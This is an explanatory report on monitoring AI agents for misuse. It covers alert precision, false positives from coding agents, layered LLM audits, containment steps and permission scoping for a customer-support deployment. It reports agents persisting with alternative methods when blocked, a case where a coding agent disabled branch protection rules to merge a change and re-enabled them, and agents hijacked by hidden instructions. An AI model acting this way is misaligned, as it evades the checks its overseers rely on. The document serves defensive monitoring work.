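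A simple malicious script usually stops when its one method fails, whereas a human intruder tries another. According to Sophos, switching methods used to distinguish human intruders from such scripts, but harmless AI agents now do it routinely. Anthropic's October report described the same persistence in Claude.

Sophos calls its data a first pass and gives percentages without counts. Totals of 73 for the blocking rules and 47 for the credential rules would produce exactly the published percentages, so the sample may be very small, although larger totals would also fit. Sophos also doesn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate how often an agent sets off a rule.

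In a separate review of a year of customer cases, Sophos examined 86 that its staff had tagged for AI involvement and confirmed that attackers were behind 34 of them (40%). This is far above Intezer's 0.02%, but Sophos counted cases rather than alerts. Analysts open a case when something already looks worth investigating, and most alerts never become cases.

### Why familiar warning signs lose value

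The Hacker News (2026) points out that security teams have long treated actions like these as strong evidence of an attack. They become weaker evidence when legitimate programs do the same things, even if intruders' behaviour hasn't changed.

Suppose an intruder on a developer's computer uses certutil to download a file on 30% of days, and a developer without a coding agent does so on one day in 3,000. An alert on these downloads then multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 0.3 × 3,000 = 900. If coding agents raise the legitimate rate to one day in 30, the same alert multiplies the odds by only 9. If one computer in 100,000 has an intruder on a given day, the odds of an intrusion after an alert fall from about 1:111 to about 1:11,000.

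Requiring several suspicious signs before alerting helps less than it used to, because an agent like Codex can produce a series of them in ten minutes. The web address is more useful, since python.org is an unlikely source of attack tools. The user's request is also more useful if the company records it, but a rule that checks only which tool ran doesn't use the address or the request.

AI agents may already trigger more detection leads (events that might deserve investigation) than people do. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) puts the rate of leads triggered by agents at 2.5 times the rate for humans. In its announcement of the report, CrowdStrike (2026) instead says that leads from agents "grew at" 2.5 times the human rate, which could be true even if they were still a minority. The first reading is more likely, because a CrowdStrike executive quoted in CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike*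 said that agents had "surged past human triggers".

CrowdStrike processes about 14 million leads a day from all sources and sends its customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or about one for every 140,000 leads. The report doesn't say how many of the leads from agents turned out to be malicious.

### Tuning rules without hiding real exposure

Ignoring every alert that a coding agent's process causes is the quickest way to reduce the noise, but it would also suppress alerts about an attacker who takes control of the agent, for example through instructions hidden in a downloaded file.

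The exemption would also hide dangerous behaviour that involves no attacker. Coding agents normally ask the user before they run a command, but users can turn these prompts off. Fishbein found that agents running without prompts were both the main risk in Intezer's data and the largest source of false positives. One noisy rule is meant to detect ClickFix, a trick in which a web page persuades people to run a malicious command, but it also fires on coding agents started without prompts. Only 37% of its AI-related alerts were benign, compared with 77% to 99% for the other noisy rules. Switching it off would remove the false reports of ClickFix, but also the evidence that agents were running without prompts.

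Automatic triage carries a similar risk. Intezer's system gave 79.8% of the AI-related alerts a benign verdict but closed 81.7% before any analyst saw them. It therefore closed at least 1.9% of the alerts, about 1,400, despite rating them suspicious or malicious. Fishbein doesn't explain why. There may be good reasons, but a company should check a sample of these closures.

Data from another security company, Pluto, also suggest that agents create more exposure through ordinary work than through attacks. *Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Pluto recorded 74,037 findings of at least medium risk in September and October. In 55% of them, an agent misused tools it was allowed to use. Less than 1% involved hidden instructions that hijacked an agent's goal. At 94% of organisations with heavy agent use, at least one session ran without permission prompts.

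In one of Pluto's cases, a project's protection rules blocked a coding agent from merging a change. The agent turned the rules off, merged the change and turned them back on. The settings were the same before and after, so the only evidence was the sequence of actions. An exemption for the agent's process would have hidden that sequence.

Sophos recommends two responses. Some rules need tuning so that they recognise known agents, while others should keep firing because the action is risky whoever takes it. Applied to cases from Sophos and Intezer, a reasonable division would be:

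| Alert | What the agent or installer was doing | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "Ransomware" in the installer for Anthropic's Claude Desktop | Installing genuine, signed software | Exempt this signed installer from the rule |
| Expand.exe copying attack tools | Setting up a shell environment | Exempt Expand.exe when this agent starts it for setup |
| Hidden PowerShell command | Formatting text in an ordinary command | Narrow the rule, as Sophos has done |
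| Decrypted browser credentials | Automating a browser | Keep the rule |
| All passwords on a Mac copied to a temporary file | Looking up one access token | Keep the rule |
| A tunnel from a laptop to the public internet | Unclear, but apparently harmless | Keep the rule |

Each exemption covers one action by one program, so every other rule still applies to the agent. A team can also keep a rule and change the setup so that the agent no longer triggers it. For instance, the agent on the Mac would not need to copy every password if it had its own access token. Fishbein recommends running agents in a container or virtual machine with restricted access, which also makes their actions easier to tell from the user's.

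### Field data on baseline alerts

The 94.1% noise figure is a poor guide to how the support company's alerts would perform, because it describes mostly coding agents and mostly fixed rules, while the company would compare narrow, repetitive work with a baseline. The company's agents don't install software or decrypt browser data, so the rules in the Intezer and Sophos studies would seldom fire on them. Those rules would miss the payroll read, which looks like any other database query. The noise could be lower because the company's agents are more predictable, or higher because first-time alerts with separate baselines would produce about 86 alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless.

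Uber has published results from a detector closer to the support company's needs. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ADR*, describe a system that covers more than 7,200 computers and over 10,000 agent sessions a day, about as many as the support company's. It records the user's request, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls. One language model screens every session, and a second investigates the suspicious ones with access to the tools' source code and the company's policies. Analysts labelled the alerts that reached them:

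- 34% were true, most often because somebody had exposed a password or access key.
- 17% were true but not malicious, mainly because Uber's own security testers had caused them.
- 49% were false, largely in complicated sessions such as the analysis of a large codebase.

A third of Uber's alerts were true, which is much better than Intezer's 5.8%, but the two figures are only roughly comparable. Uber's analysts saw only what two models had already selected, and Intezer would probably class an exposed password as a risk rather than an attack. Li and colleagues give neither the number of alerts nor the recall for this deployment.

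The same system had raised no false alerts on 260 harmless tasks in the researchers' own benchmark, where it caught 28 of 42 attacks. As with the text classifier tested on AgentDrift, the test was too small to rule out dozens of false alerts a day at Uber's volume.

Uber also found that credential alerts came in faster than people could review them, often after the credential had already left the company. It added a simple text filter that looks for passwords and keys before a prompt goes to the coding agent. The filter caught 206 real credentials with 6 false positives, a precision of 97.2%. A fixed rule can work very well for agents if its target is specific and has a recognisable form.

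Uber's detector doesn't compare an agent with its own past behaviour. Some commercial products do, including Exabeam's Agent Behavior Analytics. Pogorelec reports that 43% of respondents to an Abnormal AI survey named AI agents as their main area of investment in behavioural monitoring. However, there seems to be no published field study of how many first-time access or call-rate alerts on agents turned out to be correct.

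The closest example is a talk about Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. Notes on the talk, *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, describe a system that uses many of the signals discussed here: database calls per session, the share of the data an agent reads, how rarely agents use a column, and whether that column holds personal data. According to *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, Matt Rittinghouse presented the approach in March 2026. It combines baselines for the user, the agent and the organisation, and reportedly gives fewer false positives than user baselines alone because an agent's work is more predictable than a person's.

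If the title means that 1.8 million prompts led to 30 alerts, the system raised one alert per 60,000 prompts. At one prompt per ticket, the support company would get an alert about every six days, which is manageable. But the rate doesn't show how many of the 30 alerts were correct, and a system with very high alert thresholds would also raise few alerts while missing most of the harm.

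## Setting thresholds and deciding what an alert triggers

Reviewing an alert is worthwhile if the review prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. Let P be the chance that the alert is real, L the loss that a review averts when it is, and c the cost of the review. The company should review the alert if

P × L > c, or equivalently L > c / P.

In the opening example on base rates, the support company gets 109 alerts a day, nine of them real, so P is 8.3%. A glance at an alert takes five minutes, but a proper review, in which somebody reads the session and compares it with the ticket, takes more like 15. At $100 an hour, that is $25 per review. Reviews therefore pay if a true alert averts more than

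$25 / 0.083 ≈ $300.

Reviewing all 109 alerts each day takes 27 hours, or three nine-hour shifts, and costs about $2,700. If the company has only one reviewer, that person can handle 36 alerts a day and should start with those that have the highest P × L.

L includes only the damage that a review can still prevent. If a harmful session costs the company $1,000 on average, but a review an hour later prevents only a fifth of that, L is $200 and the reviews lose money. Faster reviews could make the alerts worthwhile without changing the detector.

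The rule applies to each alert, so an average can be misleading. Suppose the company loosens its limits, which raises recall from 90% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%. Averaged across all 209 daily alerts, reviews now cost $551 per true alert. But each additional true alert costs about $5,000, because the change adds 100 false alerts a day and only one true alert every two days. The company should stop loosening the limits when finding the next true alert would cost more than the loss it would prevent.

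### Combining signals

Suppose the company checks each session for a table that is new to the agent, for sensitive data and for a high call rate. The counts below are invented, with 10 harmful sessions among 10,000 as before:

| Alert if the session has | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new table | 6 | 100 | 5.7% | 60% |
| Sensitive data | 6 | 200 | 2.9% | 60% |
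| A high call rate | 5 | 200 | 2.4% | 50% |
| Any of the three | 9 | 445 | 2.0% | 90% |
| At least two | 5 | 50 | 9.1% | 50% |
| All three | 3 | 5 | 37.5% | 30% |

Requiring all three signals raises precision to 37.5% but misses seven of the ten harmful sessions. The payroll read could be one of the seven, because it involves a new table and sensitive data but only a single call. Using the combination to rank alerts is therefore better than discarding every alert that lacks one of the signals.

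The table shows a precision of 37.5% for the combination of a new table, sensitive data and a high call rate. Calculating precision from the separate signals gives a much higher figure. A new table is 60 times as common in harmful sessions as in legitimate ones, sensitive data 30 times and a high call rate 25 times. Multiplying these gives 45,000, which would turn odds of 1 to 999 into about 45 to 1, or a 98% chance of harm.

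The multiplication assumes that the signals are independent among legitimate sessions. If they were, all three would coincide in a legitimate session about once in 25 days. They actually do so five times a day, because one harmless cause can produce all three. For example, an agent handling a disputed refund opens a rarely used table, finds bank details in it and makes many calls to sort out the dispute. The company can avoid the error by counting how often each combination occurs in its own records. Nearly all past sessions are legitimate, so four weeks of records would contain about 140 examples of this combination.

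Microsoft (2026) combines signals for human users in Entra. Several low- or medium-confidence signals within a short period can now raise a user's risk to high, whereas previously an accumulation of such alerts was not enough. The risk calculation uses the number of attack stages the alerts cover, how varied they are, how close together they occur and whether they come from different products. Microsoft reasons that a false positive is unlikely when different products raise different types of alert. That is true only if legitimate activity rarely sets off several products at once, but the coding agents in Sophos' data set off one intrusion rule after another while installing ordinary software.

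### Severity levels and duplicate alerts

A severity level tells people how quickly to respond. AWS assigns responses by type, with automated investigation for performance anomalies, human review for behavioural ones and immediate escalation for security ones. But the payroll read is a behavioural anomaly that may also be a security incident, so the company would first have to investigate it to know which queue it belongs in. Expected loss is a more practical basis, since a rough estimate is available as soon as the alert fires:

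| Alert | Chance it is real | Loss averted if real | Expected benefit of review | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary table, new to one agent | 0.1% | $500 | $0.50 | Low |
| Bank details, new to one agent | 5% | $2,000 | $100 | Medium |
| A home address sent to an unknown email address | 30% | $5,000 | $1,500 | High |

These figures are guesses, but the levels would stay the same if any one of them were off by a factor of two. A low-severity alert is recorded without notifying anyone. A medium-severity alert goes to a reviewer the same day. A high-severity alert pauses the agent and notifies whoever is on duty.

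Duplicate alerts waste much of the reviewers' time. When an administrator renames a table, 200 agents may set off 200 alerts for the same reason. The company can group alerts that share a signal, a data source and an agent version within 24 hours. If this reduces the 100 false alerts to 40 groups and leaves the nine true alerts separate, the reviewers have 49 cases a day instead of 109. Review time falls from 27 hours to about 12, and the break-even loss falls from $300 to $136.

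Grouping can also hide an attack. If a storm leads dozens of agents to read an unfamiliar table, a malicious read of the same table is added to a case that somebody has already marked as harmless. A group should therefore reopen if a new alert involves many more rows or a customer who isn't on the ticket.

### A trial without notifications

The company should run the rules for about four weeks before turning on notifications. It can also replay them against past records to get an estimate, within hours, of how many alerts they will trigger. Google plans to let customers test their own detectors on past traffic this way, according to *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

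The detector with 109 daily alerts would produce about 3,000 in 28 days. Reviewing a random 200 of them takes 50 hours and costs $5,000. If 17 turn out to be real, the 95% confidence interval for precision is about 5% to 13%, so the break-even loss per true alert is between $190 and $460. That range is narrow enough to justify rejecting a rule that averts $50 per true alert or keeping one that averts $5,000. Events planted during the same weeks provide an estimate of recall.

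Rules that need no tuning, such as an alert on any read of payroll, should send alerts even during the silent trial. Otherwise, the company could discover four weeks later that the trial had recorded a theft.

### Feedback from reviewers

Reviewers' decisions affect later alerts, so each review option needs an exact meaning. In Entra, "confirm safe" suppresses similar alerts, while "dismiss risk" doesn't. For human users, Microsoft gives a known penetration test as an example of a risk to dismiss. The support company's planted payroll reads are also risks to dismiss, because if a reviewer confirmed one as safe, the system might not flag a real payroll read later.

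"Confirm safe" also puts human users back into a learning mode, in which the system relearns their habits. If a reviewer chooses it by mistake while an attacker controls the account, the system could learn the attacker's habits instead.

The support company can limit such mistakes by making each exemption narrow and temporary. For example, it could allow support agents to read the recall table for 90 days, but it shouldn't ignore new tables for agent 117. A second person could also check one in 20 closed alerts. If reviewers keep dismissing the same alert, somebody should find out why it returns. According to Microsoft, when a user's dismissed risk keeps coming back, the usual cause is a continuing attack on a linked account.

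### Two-stage review

A language model can read a session much faster than a person, but running one on every session is expensive. In two-stage review, a cheap statistical check selects unusual sessions and the model reads only those. Overall recall is the first stage's recall multiplied by the share of selected harmful sessions that the model flags.

Suppose the first stage selects 95% of harmful sessions and 5% of legitimate ones, and the model flags 90% of the harmful sessions it reads and 10% of the legitimate ones. The support company gets about 8.6 true alerts and 50 false ones a day, a precision of 15%. If the model read every session, it would flag 999 legitimate ones a day.

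That estimate is probably too optimistic, because it again treats related errors as independent. The legitimate sessions that the first stage selects look odd, so the model is likely to flag them too. In the tests by Abbasi and colleagues, a detector flagged hard legitimate sessions about three times as often as ordinary ones. If the model flags 30% of the selected legitimate sessions instead of 10%, it produces 150 false alerts a day and precision falls to about 5%.

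The time savings are easier to predict. *CT0* (2026) measured a two-stage classifier on 236 cases of agent risk, 21 of which went on to the slower stage. The average time was 133 milliseconds, compared with 568 when the slower stage handled every case. The slowest cases improved much less because they had to go through both stages. These slow cases matter if the check has to finish before a tool call can run.

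### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google introduced a service of this kind in September 2026. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

1. Statistical and small machine-learning models scan the traffic for outliers.
2. A further analysis reasons over the flagged sessions, reaches a verdict and explains it in ordinary language.
3. A detailed analysis examines the individual tool calls in the session and their parameters.

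Pogorelec gives the example of an inventory agent whose user asks for 100 items at a time. The agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. There may be no error or explicit policy breach, but the pattern is unusual enough to deserve a closer look.

Google Cloud gives each finding a severity level, recommended actions and a confidence score from 0 to 1, defined as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly. A company could use the score to estimate P, but it should first check whether about 80 of every 100 findings with a score near 0.8 are true anomalies. A true anomaly can be harmless, such as an agent's first read of the recall table, so the chance of harm is lower than the score.

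The service was still in private preview in December 2026, and companies have to apply for access. It covers agents that run on Google's Agent Runtime and use version 1.2 or later of its Agent Development Kit for Python. The logs must be in Google's US multi-region storage and include the content of prompts and responses. A support company that has to keep customer data in Europe, or that doesn't want a second copy of it, can't use the service in this form.

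Pogorelec (2026), in *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills*, reports test results for a new detector that looks for wasted tokens. On simulated reviews of legal documents, it raised the share of deliberate misuse that Google caught from 29% to 76%, with no additional false alarms on demanding but legitimate work. This is a good result for one kind of misuse, but it doesn't establish how many false alarms the service raises in total or how well the service would detect a payroll read.

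The checks run about two minutes behind the conversation and don't slow the agent down. Two minutes is soon enough to interrupt an agent that takes an hour to copy the customers table, but too late to stop an agent from sending an email.

### Cheaper audits of agent traces

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, put the language model in front of the action instead. Their system works in four steps:

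1. Fixed rules check each action the agent is about to take. Some rules look at the action alone, and others look for sequences, such as a read of sensitive data followed by a message to the outside.
2. If a rule matches, a language model reads the task and the agent's recent steps, and rates the action benign, suspicious or malicious.
3. One malicious rating or three suspicious ones are enough to flag the agent.
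4. The system blocks the action, terminates the agent and keeps the explanation as an incident report.

The model that did the auditing, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also revised the rules and the audit instructions over five rounds, based on missed attacks and false alarms. The researchers then tested the system on 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them harmful:

| Method | Harmful runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
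|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Rules before revision | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Rules after revision | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The revised system used 69% fewer tokens than a full audit, but its miss rate for harmful runs was about nine percentage points higher. In five of the ten runs that only the full audit caught, the rules had skipped the crucial action. Two of those five actions were browser clicks, which the trace recorded by element number, so the rules couldn't identify the button the agent had clicked.

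The lower false-positive rate is less certain. It is based on 4 false alarms in 68 safe runs, and on a separate validation set the same system flagged 8 of 33 safe runs (24.2%), even though most of that set's tasks had also appeared in the tuning data. The rule about three suspicious ratings also did worse on the validation set, where it added two detections and five false alarms, compared with eight detections and one false alarm on the test set.

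Anthropic's safeguards sometimes rejected the audit request because the trace contained harmful material, and Zhang and colleagues counted each rejection as a detection. Of the 59 detections, 14 depended on a rejection alone, and without them recall could be as low as 55.6%. In one case, a task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and removing that word was enough to stop the refusal.

During tuning, the system accepted a revision if it improved

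J = recall − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (token cost / initial token cost).

This formula gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of false positives. At the support company, one more point of recall adds one true alert every ten days, while one more point of false positives adds 100 false alerts a day. Under the cost rule, equal weights are right only if each true alert averts a loss of about $25,000, which is 1,000 times the cost of a review. A company with less at stake should give false positives more weight.

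At the test-set rates, the support company would get about seven true alerts and 590 false ones a day. Since the system terminates every agent it flags, false alerts would stop each of the 200 agents about three times a day.

### Notifying, pausing and revoking credentials

An agent handles about 5.6 tickets an hour. If each delayed ticket costs $10, the main responses compare as follows:

| Response | What it stops | Cost if the alert is false |
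|---|---|---|
| Notify a person | Nothing until the person acts | One review, $25 |
| Block one call | That call, though the agent may try another way | Part of one ticket |
| Pause the agent for 15 minutes | Everything the agent would do next | 1.4 delayed tickets, $14, plus the review |
| Revoke its credentials for four hours | Also any restarted copy with the same credentials | 22 delayed tickets, about $220, plus the review |

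Let D be the additional loss that the company averts by stopping a harmful agent immediately instead of waiting for a reviewer, and s the cost of stopping a harmless one. An automatic stop pays if

P × D > (1 − P) × s.

At a precision of 8.3% there are 11 false alerts for every true one, so D has to exceed 11 times s, which is about $150 for the pause and $2,500 for the revocation. Automatic pauses are therefore reasonable for many alerts if somebody reviews them quickly. If each of the 109 alerts paused an agent for 15 minutes, the company would lose 1.5% of its agents' working time. With a two-hour wait for a reviewer, it would lose 12%.

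Blocking a single call is milder still. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a preview feature that uses a model to check each call against the company's rules before the call runs. Blocking suits the email to the stranger, since the agent can still answer the customer by other means. However, agents often work around restrictions, so repeated blocks in one session should trigger a pause.

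For serious cases, AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends this order:

1. Save the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. Attach a policy that denies everything to the agent's role, which is the identity AWS uses to authorise it. The role itself remains available to investigators.
3. Notify the workflows that depend on the agent, so that they switch to a safe alternative, such as a queue for human staff.

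Ending the agent's process isn't enough, because a person or program could restart it with the same identity and permissions. Saving the agent's memory before ending the process preserves evidence that would otherwise be lost, but the agent can keep acting in the meantime. If the company can freeze the agent without erasing its memory, it should do that first. It should also close the agent's open database connections, because an AWS policy may not affect a connection that relies on a separate password.

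AWS recommends starting this sequence automatically, since a manual process can leave a harmful agent running for hours. It also recommends testing the procedure every quarter and requiring more than one person to approve the agent's return, which makes a wrong revocation slow to reverse. If the support company pauses the agent automatically and has a person decide whether to revoke its credentials, it can stop the agent almost as quickly, with much less disruption when the alert is wrong.

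Revoking access costs far more if the agents share an identity. The support company's 200 agents share one database account, and revoking it would delay about 4,400 tickets in four hours and cost $44,000. By the same rule, D would have to be almost $500,000. The company needs separate accounts before it can contain one agent without cutting off the others.

### Could narrow permissions replace first-access alerts?

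One objection to alerts on first-time access is that an agent shouldn't have access to data it doesn't need. If the support agents can't read payroll, the company doesn't have to detect payroll reads, pay someone to review them or respond after the harm is done. Removing the permission also works against an agent or attacker clever enough to look normal. And a company that knows its agents' jobs well enough to judge whether an access was legitimate arguably knows enough to write the permissions.

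*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this view. It used 600 tasks at a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions, weighting riskier permissions more heavily. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. When a small language model also read each task description and granted only the permissions it predicted the task would need, the reduction rose to 84.4%.

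The same model withheld at least one necessary permission on 21% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 11%, but granted more unnecessary permissions. Both exceeded the 10% limit that Noyan had set in advance. At the support company, even 11% would leave 1,100 tickets a day stuck or waiting for a person, ten times the number of alerts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that such systems should be judged by false denials and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent.

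Noyan's permissions are also broad. Reading a database is a single permission, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model could grant access to order data but refuse access to payroll data. On a support desk, the ticket is the task description, so a malicious customer could write one to obtain more access. Noyan acknowledges that a manipulated description would lead the model to grant too much.

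Some needs only become clear during the task. In an example from *Trident* (2026), an agent has to pay somebody whose name appears only in an email it hasn't read yet. Somebody approves a template in advance, such as one payment to a supplier on file, up to a fixed amount, and the agent fills in the name later. The support company could use the same idea to limit each session to the customer on the ticket, which would prevent many of the worst cases.

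A template works when the company knows what kind of need will arise but not the details. It can't cover a recalled kettle if nobody expected support agents to need recall data. Refusing that read would leave a customer without a safety warning, while allowing it with an alert costs at most $25 for a review. For a rarely used table with bank details, it may be better to make the agent ask for approval first, so that the company learns of the read before it happens instead of afterwards.

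Companies also leave permissions broader than they intend. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one analysis in which cloud identities used 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. These figures are a reason to tighten permissions, but they also suggest that many companies won't finish doing so soon.

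The objection therefore holds for payroll but not for the recall table. The company should remove every permission it can identify as unnecessary and use first-access alerts for the rest. Noyan's system has an observe-only mode that logs the permissions it would have refused but doesn't block any tickets. The company could use those logs to help rank first-access alerts.

### A specification for the support agents

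Before turning on the alerts, the company removes access to payroll, gives each agent its own database account and sends the ticket number with every query. It records the nine fields described earlier, along with derived facts about customer numbers and email addresses. Someone who knows the job reviews the list of tables and labels the sensitive ones.

The rules then run for four weeks without alerting anyone, except for those on refused queries and outgoing personal details. AWS suggests monitoring two signals for customer-support agents, outgoing email and access to other customers' data. The rules cover both, but the email rule checks content instead of volume.

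| Signal | Baseline | Limit | Severity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused query on an existing table | None | 1 in a session | Medium | Check the ticket for hidden instructions |
| Refused queries on existing tables | None | 3 in a session | High | Pause the agent |
| Ordinary table new to the agent | Agent's last 28 days | First read | Low | Send the session to a language model |
| Several tables new to the agent | Agent's last 28 days | 5 in a day | High | Pause the agent |
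| Table new to all agents | Group's last 12 months | First read | Medium, or high if sensitive | Ask the table's owner; pause if sensitive |
| Sensitive table new to the agent | Agent's last 28 days | First read | Medium | Compare the read with the ticket |
| Customer who isn't on the ticket | Ticket | 1 other customer | Medium | Check the reason for the lookup |
| Many customers on one ticket | None | More than 3 | High | Pause the agent |
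| Personal details sent to an address not on file | Customer's record | First attempt | High | Block the email and pause the agent |
| Data calls in an hour | Group's last 28 days | 63 | Medium | Compare with the number of tickets |
| Data calls in five minutes | None | 34 | High | Pause; send loops to developers |
| Running excess of calls per ticket (CUSUM) | 3.6 calls per ticket | 50, with an allowance of 0.27 | Medium | Find when the increase began |
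| Rows returned on one ticket | Group's last 28 days, by task type | Level exceeded on 1 ticket in 10,000 | High | Pause the agent |
| Calls per ticket, all agents | Group's last 28 days | Hourly average of 3.9 | Medium | Check recent changes to the agents |
| An hour with closed tickets but no data calls | None | 1 hour | Low | Send to developers |

Across 200 agents, raising the CUSUM limit from the single-agent value of 27 to 50 cuts false alarms from about 15 a day to about one, but detecting three extra reads an hour then takes about 29 working hours. The limits on customers, refused queries and five-minute bursts are starting values, which the company should adjust after the trial.

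With these settings, the reviewer can expect about ten false alerts a day on sensitive tables, two on hourly calls, one from the CUSUM and one on rows returned. At 15 minutes each, those 14 alerts take three and a half hours and leave time for another 22 reviews. The language model reads about 76 ordinary first-time accesses a day. If it flags 10% to 30% of them, it adds between 8 and 23 alerts, and the higher figure would overload the reviewer even without any customer mismatches to review. In that case, the company should raise the model's threshold or keep its flags for weekly checks.

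Alerts with the same signal, table and agent version are grouped into one case for 24 hours. Reviewers exempt a harmless pattern for at most 90 days, and they dismiss planted events and one-off approvals without creating an exemption. If a reviewer confirms harm, the company freezes the agent, saves its memory, revokes its credentials, closes its connections and sends its open tickets to human staff. Two people must approve the agent's return to service.
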